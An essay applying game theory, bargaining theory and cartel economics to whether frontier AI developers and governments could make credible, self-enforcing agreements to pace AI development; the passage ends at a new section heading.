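# Can rival AI developers, regulators and states make credible safety agreements?

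## What makes a promise between rivals credible

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, each called in November 2026 for limits that would bind the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, outlined a law that would include pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable systems advance without stopping work. OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, which could be loosened as safety techniques improve. Both calls came on 30 November, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) noted that there were no formal agreements to pause or slow down. No agreement among developers to observe the limits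 proposed in November has come to light since.

A party may want a limit and still not trust its rivals to observe it. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and adds that it lost ground to competitors when it paused in September. Any agreement on pace, whether between companies or governments, has to address that worry by giving each party that would lose from a broken promise reason to believe the other side will keep it.

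### Binding oneself

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) treats a commitment as a freedom that someone gives up on purpose and cannot take back. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and the seller knows it, so the seller has no reason to believe the buyer when he swears he will not pay more than $16,000. Suppose, though, that the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than it is worth to him. The seller now believes his refusal because the seller can see that his incentives have changed.

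Schelling also points out that the seller can undo this arrangement by offering the third person a small sum to call off the bet. A commitment is weaker when the person who holds it is easier to reach or persuade. The same weakness could arise when rival companies set up and pay for the body that will supervise them.

The house buyer commits himself in order to pressure the seller, whereas a promise is a commitment made to the other party for that party's benefit. A bargain needs a promise whenever it leaves someone a reason to cheat. Law books list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Schelling saw that it is a privilege because nobody would lend money to a company without it. He also describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to let his captive go. The captive would gladly swear never to talk, but even if he is honest, neither of them can find a way to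 make the oath credible, because nothing will hold him to it once he is free.

So a credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe, because the promiser will still want, or be forced, to keep it when the time comes. Courts and regulators can do the forcing. Where there is no one to do it, everything rests on the wanting, and the parties need a self-enforcing agreement: one that each keeps because breaking it would leave that party worse off. Schelling thought many agreements hold only because both sides expect further bargains, and value those above what they could grab by cheating today. He suggested manufacturing such a future where none exists. If two people will each give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, neither wants to pay first. Split the gift into a hundred instalments of $10,000, paid in turn, and neither ever has more than $10,000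 at risk. (Nothing stands behind the last instalment, so the device is not airtight, but the loss from a betrayal there is small.)

A promise also has to concern something the other side can observe. If a country promises to stimulate exports "as much as possible", no one can check whether it has kept its word, and Schelling concludes that the bargain may have to name an arbitrary figure instead. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to wreck the island. A developer's promise to proceed carefully is likewise too vague for verification, in which each party, or someone they all accept, checks that the others comply.

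### Two games a race might resemble

How much binding the parties need depends on what each would do if it felt sure of the other. Game theorists separate the possibilities with small tables of payoffs. In the tables below, developers A and B each choose whether to hold back or to race; the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative and only their order matters for the basic argument. Here is the prisoner's dilemma:

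| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **A races** | 60, 0 | 20, 20 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 60 by racing and 50 by holding back. If B races, A gets 20 by racing and nothing by holding back. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and get 20 each instead of the 50 each they would get if both held back. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, calls this game a classic commitment problem because, without binding promises, every stable outcome is worse for both players than one they could have reached with them.

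Now lower a single payoff, the reward for racing while the other holds back, from 60 to 40. The result is the stag hunt, named after hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, uses exactly these numbers for two people who can be friendly or aggressive:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
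| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

A now does best to hold back if B holds back, and to race if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing course alone. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 50*q* to A and racing is worth 40*q* + 20(1 − *q*), so A does better by holding back when *q* is above two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 60*q* + 20(1 − *q*), which is always more than 50*q*, even if A is certain that B will hold back.

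This difference matters a lot to anyone drafting an agreement. Developers in a stag hunt need reassurance that the others will cooperate, and inspection or even a well-timed public announcement might provide it. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma could watch each other's every move and still race, so the agreement has to change what they gain by cheating. Cooperation can still be hard in a stag hunt, even though everyone prefers the good equilibrium. Some economists have suggested ignoring the bad equilibrium because of that shared preference, but Myerson disagrees. He imagines an island where people have come to expect aggression. Anyone there who tries being friendly alone sees their payoff drop from 20 to 0, and only someone everybody listens to can change what they all expect.

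Which of the two games an AI race resembles depends on what a developer thinks it would gain by racing ahead alone. If it expects a commanding lead in markets or military power, the payoff looks like the 60 in the first table. If it thinks that hurrying makes it more likely to lose control of its own system, the lead may be worth less to it than shared restraint, and the payoff looks like the 40 in the second. OpenAI writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, which is the preference of a player in a stag hunt. But a company with the first table's payoffs would have every reason to publish the same sentence, since it does best when its rivals hold back. The two sides may also have different payoffs. If A has the payoffs of the first table and B those of the second, A races, and B, knowing this, races too.

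### Why rivals do not simply settle

The tables allow each side only two choices. Real rivals can bargain over terms, which makes their failures to agree more puzzling. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) put the puzzle in the form that most later work in political science has taken up. Both sides know beforehand that a war will lose them money and lives. They could avoid those losses by signing, at the start, whatever settlement the fighting would lead to. The lack of a world government to stop them from fighting explains little, because it does not prevent them from making a deal they would both prefer.

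Suppose A and B can either divide a prize worth 1 or fight for it. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. A can therefore expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both do better with any division that gives A more than 0.5 and B more than 0.3, which means A's share must be between 0.5 and 0.7. This is the bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to open conflict or, in the case of AI, to an unrestrained race. In Fearon's notation, it runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and the *c*'s are each side's costs, so its width is the sum of the two costs. Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the prize can be divided.

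The costs in this formula are measured relative to the prize. If the prize grows tenfold while the damage from fighting stays the same, each cost shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 and the range narrows to between 0.59 and 0.61. Developers who expect enormous gains from superintelligence may therefore find little to agree on, unless the race endangers the prize itself. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* defines the costs as the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a tenth, A expects 0.54 and B expects 0.36, so the range runs from 0.54 to 0.64 however large the prize becomes. A shared belief that racing could ruin things for the winner too therefore does much to keep a deal possible.

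Fearon gives three reasons why deals inside the range fail. One is that the parties have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Suppose B believes its own chance of winning is 0.7, while A still puts its own chance at 0.6. B now demands 0.6 and A demands 0.5, so no split satisfies both. Fully rational parties with the same information ought to reach the same estimate, so the disagreement must come from something one of them knows and the other does not. Talking alone doesn't resolve it, because each side gains by misrepresenting what it knows. A developer with a mediocre model might hint that it has a better one in the laboratory to win a more generous limit, while a developer with a surprisingly capable model might keep quiet about it to avoid a tighter limit.

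Another answer is that rivals cannot commit to a deal. Both prefer it to fighting, but one of them would have reason to break it later. The remaining answer is that the stakes may be indivisible, like a throne that only one prince can hold. Fearon finds this less convincing, because rivals can usually pay compensation, link one issue to another, or draw lots (Mafia families have shared out construction contracts by lottery). Powell argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. In the example above, a lottery giving A the whole prize with probability 0.6 is worth more to each side than a fight with the same odds, because it avoids the losses of fighting. But the loser must then accept the result. If being first to superintelligence turns out to be a prize of this kind, an agreement to share the benefits will depend on the winner keeping its promise.

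### Shifting power and uncertain intentions

Two explanations have developed from these answers. According to the power-shift explanation, agreements fail because a party that expects to grow stronger cannot bind its future self to today's terms, even if it sincerely wants to. The other side can see that the terms will be open to revision once power has shifted, and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. This can happen even when neither side is deceitful or misinformed. Powell favours this explanation over private information as an account of long conflicts, because a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, by which time the fighters know each other well. He calls this emphasis a research "bet" and concedes that the shift in power has to be very large, so a reader might doubt that it happens often. Such a shift may be possible in AI, because under recursive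 self-improvement AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of it, and a lead of a few months might widen quickly.

The intentions explanation starts from each party's doubt about whether the other wants to cooperate or to exploit it. British policy towards Germany in the 1930s is an example. After Hitler annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan of the British Foreign Office was willing to believe that this might be the first step in an eastward expansion, but he warned against rushing to that conclusion. According to Powell, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the hope of finding one that would satisfy Germany. War came as the uncertainty faded and Britain grew confident that no concession it could accept would be enough. This should temper hopes for inspection, because learning the truth about a rival saves an agreement when both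 parties meant to keep it but may end the agreement when one did not.

### Who could enforce a promise

Three relationships are at issue, and the means of enforcement differ in each.

A contract between developers could in principle let each sue the other for breaking it, but competition law is an obstacle because companies that agree to hold back their products look like a cartel. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's view that governments may need to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. If developers cannot enforce an agreement in court, they can rely only on each other's threat to resume racing and on whatever customers and staff can do. Amodei gives some weight to staff. He says that recruits told the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them, and that those companies then took an interest in the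 same practices. He is not a neutral source, though, and a practice that attracts recruits is easier to copy than one that would make a company lose its lead.

Turning promises into law is attractive because a regulator can compel a developer to comply. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei considers voluntary steps insufficient and believes only legislation will bring wide compliance. Under his proposal, the regulator could block the release of a model it judged too dangerous. But the regulator makes promises too, and a developer that opens its files wants to know that the rules will not change afterwards. Courts can hold a government to its own statutes, and a statute that is slow to amend constrains the officials who work under it. Schelling saw an advantage in this constraint, because American negotiators bound by law to a position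 are easier to believe when Congress clearly will not meet in time to change the law.

No court or regulator can compel states to keep an agreement, so it has to be self-enforcing. Schelling observes that rulers who distrusted each other once exchanged hostages. Amodei wants coordination with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls, and NDTV Profit reports that he also warned that agreements with authoritarian governments must deal with the risk of secret non-compliance.

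An agreement between rivals often depends on parties outside it. American developers have less reason to honour a pact among themselves if Chinese developers don't join, and a government can credibly promise restraint to a foreign rival only if it can make its own companies comply.

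## Checking whether breaking the agreement pays: lessons from rival firms

In the prisoner's dilemma above, two developers race partly because they choose only once. Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats today later faces rivals who have stopped cooperating. Whether that prospect deters cheating depends on whether the company would lose more from the end of cooperation than it would gain by cheating.

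Suppose a developer earns C in each period while everyone complies. If it cheats while the others comply, it earns D for one period, after which the deal collapses and it earns N in every period that follows. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a party values the next period's payoff relative to this period's. Complying for ever is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

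δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With C = 3, D = 5 and N = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A developer with δ = 0.9 gets 30 by complying and 14 by cheating (5 at once and 9 from the race that follows), so it complies. One with δ = 0.4 gets 5 by complying and about 5.7 by cheating, so it cheats. A period is the time rivals need to notice a breach and respond, so slow detection lowers δ.

A firm that cheats gains an extra 2 today but loses 2 in every later period. At δ = 0.9, those later losses are worth 18 today, so the gain from cheating would have to grow ninefold before the deal broke.

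Passing this test makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a developer earns nothing in a period when it holds back alone. If it expects its rival to race whatever it does, then at δ = 0.9 it gets 9 by trying to cooperate first and 10 by racing from the start, so mutual racing is also stable. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and the developers still need a reason to expect mutual cooperation. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help AI companies cooperate. One is trust, and the other four concern these payoffs: a high C, a D not far above it, a low N, and a small loss for a company that holds back alone.

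The number of parties also matters. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveys research on cartels, groups of rival firms that agree to fix prices or divide up a market. In the simplest model, *n* firms share a monopoly's profit equally, a firm that cheats can take all of it for one period, and the price war that follows leaves no profit for any firm. The threshold is then 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten.

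### A race that might end

In each period, there is also a chance *h* that the race ends for good, because someone wins it or a disaster puts everyone out of business. Later payoffs count only if the race is still going, so δ becomes δ(1 − *h*). A developer with δ = 0.9 and the payoffs above complies as long as 0.9(1 − *h*) is at least 0.5, so the deal fails once *h* exceeds about 0.44. That margin looks generous if a period lasts three months, since developers would have to see a chance of about 44% that the race ends within the quarter.

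A winner-takes-all prize narrows the margin, because a developer that cheats gains a better chance at the prize as well as one period of higher payoff. Suppose cheating raises a developer's chance of winning a prize worth 100 by 10 percentage points. D then rises from 5 to 15, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.86. With δ = 0.9, the agreement now fails once *h* exceeds about 0.05. This calculation still overstates the agreement's stability, because a developer that cheats and wins never faces the punishment.

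Dow Chemical had agreed with German bromine producers to stay out of certain regions. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, Levenstein and Suslow recount, Dow saw that they could no longer punish it and began selling in those regions. Rivals would likewise be unable to punish a developer whose lead they could not close.

AI development may not have a finishing line. In 2019, Askell and colleagues called the case for a finishing line speculative and thought companies might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, which would keep *h* low. But the test depends on what the developers believe. If they expect recursive self-improvement to settle the contest soon, they will act as if the agreement has a short future, even if they are wrong.

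### Price wars and booms

Rival firms in cartels have long tried to keep agreements that no court would enforce. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price-cutting would destroy cartels. Edward Green and Robert Porter reached a different conclusion in 1984, using a model that Levenstein and Suslow summarise. In the model, a firm sees the price fall but cannot tell whether a rival has secretly overproduced or customers have bought less. If firms forgave every fall, cheating would go unpunished, so they answer a sharp fall with a price war and then go back to cooperating. This threat stops firms from cheating, but price wars still break out whenever demand is unexpectedly weak.

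A developer whose rival suddenly releases a much better model faces the same problem, since the rival might have secretly broken the agreement or had a clever idea. Temporary punishment works less well here than it does between firms setting prices. Firms can raise prices again after a price war, but developers who race for six months as a punishment will still have the more capable systems afterwards.

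Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner (1986) modeled a cartel whose members can see everything but still struggle to keep their agreement when business booms. Undercutting the others brings in more than usual during a boom, while the punishment comes later, when sales have returned to normal. In the numbers above, a boom that raised the gain from cheating past 18 would break the deal. The cartel avoids this by lowering its price during the boom, which reduces the gain from cheating. For AI, the counterpart of a boom is a research breakthrough, and a pact that copied the cartel would have to relax its limit just when capabilities were jumping.

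Evidence from real cartels is mixed on whether booms make agreements break down. Andrew Dick found that American export cartels were more likely to end in downturns that firms could see coming. Steven Webb found that German cartels before the First World War held up in downturns, and that the more successful members grew tired of the restrictions when prosperity returned. When cartels break down may depend on whether good times tend to last, because a lasting boom raises the value of the agreement as well as the temptation to break it. Suslow separately found that unpredictable demand did more to destabilise cartels than industry structure or the cartel's own organisation. George Symeonidis found collusion most likely in markets growing at a moderate pace, and suggested that very rapid growth brings uncertainty and new entrants, both of which are common in frontier AI.

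### What ends a cartel

Cartels last longer than Stigler's argument would suggest. In the large samples that Levenstein and Suslow compare, the average duration ranges from 3.7 to 10 years, and it is about five years across the studies. Many cartels collapse within a year, but others last for decades, and the diamond cartel went a hundred years before its first breakdown. About half of cartels lasted less than five years, while between 12 and 37 per cent, depending on the sample, lasted ten years or more. Among nineteen industries that scholars have studied in detail, the median was six years.

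These figures come from cartels that prosecutors caught or whose records survived, and no one knows how the others fared. Some agreements also remained formally in force long after they had stopped affecting prices.

In the detailed case studies, new competitors ended just over a third of the cartels, failed bargaining ended about a quarter, and secret cheating ended fewer than one in ten. In the large samples, "cheating and disagreement" accounts for between 24 and 59 per cent of breakdowns, but that category includes quarrels over market shares as well as broken promises. Cheating may have threatened more cartels than it ended. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that firms serious about colluding invest so much in watching each other that cheating becomes a secondary problem. Industries where firms cannot watch each other may never form a lasting cartel.

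Successful cartels put more effort into monitoring their members than into punishing those who cheated. Members of a citric acid cartel in the 1990s shared monthly sales figures, and a company that had sold more than its quota by the end of the year had to buy from one that had sold less. American sugar refiners used their trade institute as a kind of court where a firm accused of cheating could prove its innocence. Other cartels sold everything through a single agency, so members could not cut prices on their own.

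*Breaking up is Hard to Do*, a later study by Levenstein and Suslow, supports this picture statistically. Cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, though retaliation may be a symptom of a cartel already in trouble. The study also found that changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long a cartel lasted, while market interest rates did not. Since an agreement holds only if its least patient member keeps to it, a drafter should look at each signatory's own position. A developer that must raise money next month may have a much lower δ than a rival with years of cash.

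### Two industries that policed themselves

Price-fixing is an awkward model for a safety agreement because the firms involved want higher profits and the public wants the agreement to fail. Industry self-regulation is a closer model. The American chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and people rarely distinguished one chemical company from another.

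Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the ten principles and six codes of its Responsible Care programme. The codes contained more than a hundred management practices and told companies to reduce waste continuously, but didn't say by how much. Each company assessed itself once a year and sent in the result, signed by its chief executive, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

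King and Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then cleaned up more slowly than non-members.

When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members' and non-members' rates of improvement pointed the same way but was no longer statistically significant. Their models explained only a small part of why some firms improved faster. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier. It is safer to conclude only that the study found no sign that the programme sped up members' improvement. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted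 emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members' rate of improvement rose.

King and Lenox explain this as opportunism. Membership hid a company's carelessness and let it share the reputation of careful ones. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the harm from failing to self-regulate often falls on the whole industry, so no single company has much reason to prevent it. Under the test, a company that shirked gave up almost nothing, because nobody would find out or punish it. The industry replied to the research, in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had since replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

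American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees's study of it, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is named for the risk the operators shared, that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. INPO assesses its members' plants, and it twice passed its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which can then inspect the plant. In one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But the regulator was also tightening its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

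King and Lenox offer several reasons why INPO might have worked better. It had fewer companies to watch, and regulation had already reduced the competition between them, so an operator that skimped on safety could not use the savings to take a rival's customers. That kept D close to C. The regulator, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", made the consequences of cheating much worse. Frontier developers are few, like the nuclear operators, but they compete at least as hard as chemical companies. A voluntary institute modelled on INPO would therefore need a regulator's backing even more than INPO did.

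### Hostages

Companies can pledge assets to each other much as Schelling's distrustful rulers exchanged hostages. A hostage in this sense is any asset that a party loses if it cheats. Oliver Williamson developed the idea in *Credible Commitments: Using Hostages to Support Exchange* (1983). Suppose a supplier has to build a specialised plant to serve one buyer. The supplier hesitates because the plant may be worth little to anyone else if the buyer cancels. The buyer can reassure the supplier by pledging an asset of its own, which it forfeits if it cancels.

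The test also shows how large a hostage has to be. If a developer that cheats forfeits an asset worth 1, D falls from 5 to 4 and the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.33. If the asset is worth 2, cheating gains nothing even in the short run, so even the most impatient developer will comply. With the earlier winner-takes-all prize, where D was 15, the asset would have to be worth 12 to remove the gain from cheating, which is four times what a developer earns in a period of honest cooperation. Someone must also be able to seize the asset afterwards, and a company that expects to be beyond anyone's reach once it wins will not worry much about losing it.

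The holder of a hostage may invent a breach to keep the asset. Williamson's answer was to choose something that the giver values but the holder does not. A rival would value money, so a developer would do better to deposit it with a third party that gains nothing from a breach.

The nuclear operators never had to arrange hostages, meaning something each would lose by breaking the agreement, because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. AI developers may already share some of this risk, since a disaster at one company could bring severe regulation on the rest. But King and Lenox warn that when an industry's reputation is at stake, a trade association can sometimes protect its members by improving public opinion without fixing the underlying problem. Fishermen who overfish don't have that option, because they run out of fish whatever the public thinks.

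### When one developer gains by going slower

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that a developer that holds back while its rivals race need not lose. The race models so far assume that it does. In the paper's model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone.

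If one firm can convince its rivals that it will go more slowly and spend more on safety, they should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The committed firm gives up some of its chance of winning in return for a safer race. Whether this pays depends on how far the others respond. Take two firms with equal chances of a prize worth 100 and a 70 per cent chance that the race ends without catastrophe. Each can expect 35. If one commits to going slower, its chance of winning might drop to 45 per cent while the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises to 80 per cent, which gives it 36. If its rival barely reacts and the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises only to 75 per cent, it gets about 34 and should not have committed. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from the Chicago paper.)

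A chief executive's announcement alone is unlikely to convince rivals. In the model, each additional competitor also pushes the others to move faster, and beyond a critical number they keep racing even though the expected losses from reaching AGI outweigh the gains. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how much one developer's restraint might achieve, with discouraging results. In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Under a common rule limiting the computing power each spends on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 4 per cent. If only one laboratory adopts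 the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but not to that pace. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate. When he lowers it to 25 per cent, competition for the prize explains a smaller but still large part of the excess danger.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development or set penalties. He argues that audits might make each system safer, but that a laboratory would still gain as much as before by hurrying.

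In some models, shared danger helps rivals cooperate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The further the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of safety, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can be stable, as in a stag hunt, and at high risk only pacing is stable. Pacing doesn't require government intervention, but it is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

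*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that rivals race under a wider range of conditions as the shared risk grows. The conclusions differ largely because the two models treat the loser differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind still earns profits, which a disaster would take away. In the *Strategic Preemption* model, the winner takes the prize and leaves little for anyone else, so a firm that expects to lose has almost nothing to protect by being careful. Drafters who want fear of catastrophe to support an agreement therefore have to make sure that a firm that comes second still gets something of value.

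### How far developers resemble a cartel

The most encouraging part of the analogy is that there are few frontier developers, which lowers the threshold for cooperation and makes each member easier to watch. But new competitors were the most common cause of breakdown in the cartel case studies, and an AI pact may be more vulnerable to them than a cartel is. Cartels attract entrants by raising prices, whereas a pact that slows its members lets outsiders catch up even if the members earn nothing extra from it. The cost of training frontier models keeps many companies out, but it won't stop a well-funded rival or a foreign developer with state backing.

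The analogy with cartels is weakest when a developer could gain a one-off lead by cheating. A cartel member that cheats sells more for a few months and then faces a price war among firms much like itself. The repeated-game test also assumes that rivals stay evenly matched, because it treats every period as the same. But a developer that cheats at the right moment may gain an advantage that compounds, so its rivals' punishment gets weaker each time they apply it. The long lives of some cartels are therefore weak evidence of how an AI agreement would fare near a decisive breakthrough. They are better evidence for periods of steadier progress, when rivals can still catch up and developers have more reason to preserve the agreement.

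Cartels raise prices for customers, so governments usually try to break them up, whereas an agreement to limit dangerous AI could protect people who never signed it. Governments might therefore support such an agreement, if competition law allows. Japanese export cartels, which had active state support, lasted an average of ten years, the longest of any large sample in Levenstein and Suslow's survey.

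However, the developers' calculations leave out the same outsiders. C, D and N measure only what the companies earn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report finds limited evidence of how well these work over time. Even Gan's common rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff and ignores losses to everyone else. Developers could therefore agree on a pace that none of them has reason to exceed but that is still too fast for the public.

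## Checking whether a shift in power would undo the agreement

The repeated-game test does not account for shifts in power, which can lead the side losing power to fight or race now because it expects worse terms later. A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how large the shift must be to have this effect.

### Why the declining side may not wait

Suppose two sides divide a prize worth 1 in every period. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize from then on. The declining side would win a fight today with probability *p* = 0.6, and fighting would reduce what it gets by *c* = 0.1 in every period. It therefore expects 0.5 a period from fighting, which is worth 5 today at a discount factor of δ = 0.9.

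If the declining side waits, its chance of winning falls by Δ and stays there. If Δ is 0.1, fighting later would bring it only 0.4 a period, and the rising side, which makes the later offers, has no need to offer more than that. Even if the rising side gives up all of today's prize, waiting is worth 1 now and 0.4 in each later period, or 4.6 in all, so the declining side does better to fight now.

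Fighting leaves both sides worse off. At peace they would share a total of 10. If conflict also costs the rising side 0.1 a period, they share only 8, with 5 going to the declining side and 3 to the rising side. The rising side would gladly promise the declining side 0.45 in every later period, because peace would then give the declining side 5.05 and the rising side 4.95. But both sides know in advance that once the declining side has lost power, it will accept 0.4 rather than fight, so the rising side will offer only 0.4.

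In general, the declining side prefers conflict, even when offered the whole prize today, if

(*p* − *c*)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(*p* − Δ − *c*)/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − *p* + *c*).

With the numbers above, a shift of about 0.06 is enough to undo the agreement. At δ = 0.5 it takes a shift of 0.5, which would cut the declining side's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.1. Patience protected the agreement in the repeated game, but here it makes the agreement easier to undo, because a patient party cares more about the long period of bad terms ahead and less about one generous payment today.

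Renegotiating more often would not solve the problem. Less power would shift between meetings, but the two sides would also have less to hand over at each one. If each period in the example is a year and the sides meet every quarter instead, a shift of about 0.05 a year still leads to conflict.

### Who keeps what peace saves

This model is a simplification, and a lot depends on its assumption that the rising side makes every later offer. That lets the rising side keep everything the two save by not fighting. Powell proved a more general condition in 2004, in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, and Powell restated it two years later. Write *B* for the value today of all the prizes to come, and *M*<sub>R</sub> and *M*<sub>D</sub> for what the rising and declining sides could each secure by fighting. Bargaining must break down when

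δ*M*<sub>R</sub>(next period) − *M*<sub>R</sub>(now) > *B* − [*M*<sub>R</sub>(now) + *M*<sub>D</sub>(now)].

The left-hand side measures how much the rising party's payoff from fighting is about to grow. The right-hand side is what the two parties would together lose by fighting today. The rising party will never accept less than it could get by fighting, so once its payoff from fighting has grown enough, too little is left to keep the declining party at peace.

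In the example, *B* is 10, *M*<sub>R</sub> is 3 and *M*<sub>D</sub> is 5, so peace saves 2. Powell's condition then requires a shift of about 0.26, more than four times the shift required in the simple model. For shifts between 0.06 and 0.26, peace depends on how the two sides will share the later savings. The table gives the smallest shift that leads to conflict at δ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.6.

| Cost of conflict to each side, per period | Rising side keeps all later savings (simple model) | Even split | Declining side keeps all later savings (Powell's condition) |
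|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.47 |

Doubling the damage from conflict makes peace much safer if the declining side gets a good share of the benefit of avoiding conflict, but hardly any safer if it gets none. Greater damage makes fighting less attractive today, but it also weakens the declining side's threat to fight later, so the rising side can offer it less. A shared fear of catastrophe therefore gives an AI agreement little protection unless the party falling behind can count on some of the benefit of restraint.

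The declining side also fights because today's prize is too small to compensate it. With Δ at 0.1, it would need 1.4 now, but the whole prize is only 1. In Powell's later chapter, the size of the prize varies from period to period, and conflict is more likely when the prize is small. He adds that the rising side can ease the problem by borrowing or getting outside aid. Large AI developers can raise money. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 raised $81 billion. But a rival might not accept money in exchange for its position, and a government worried about its security probably wouldn't.

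According to Powell, the same mechanism operates in surprise attacks. A state that bargains instead of striking first gives its rival the chance to strike, which shifts power towards the rival. The mechanism also operates when states bargain over a source of power, because each concession strengthens the rival and lets it demand more. Advanced chips are an obvious example in AI.

Powell also describes a reason to fight even when power isn't shifting. Suppose the declining side's power instead holds steady and it receives 0.6 a period, but it must spend 0.15 a period on its defences. Peace is then worth 4.5 to it, less than the 5 it would get from conflict. Keeping level in AI is also expensive, so a developer might race in the hope of ending the contest rather than keep paying to stay in it indefinitely.

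### Bargaining over power itself

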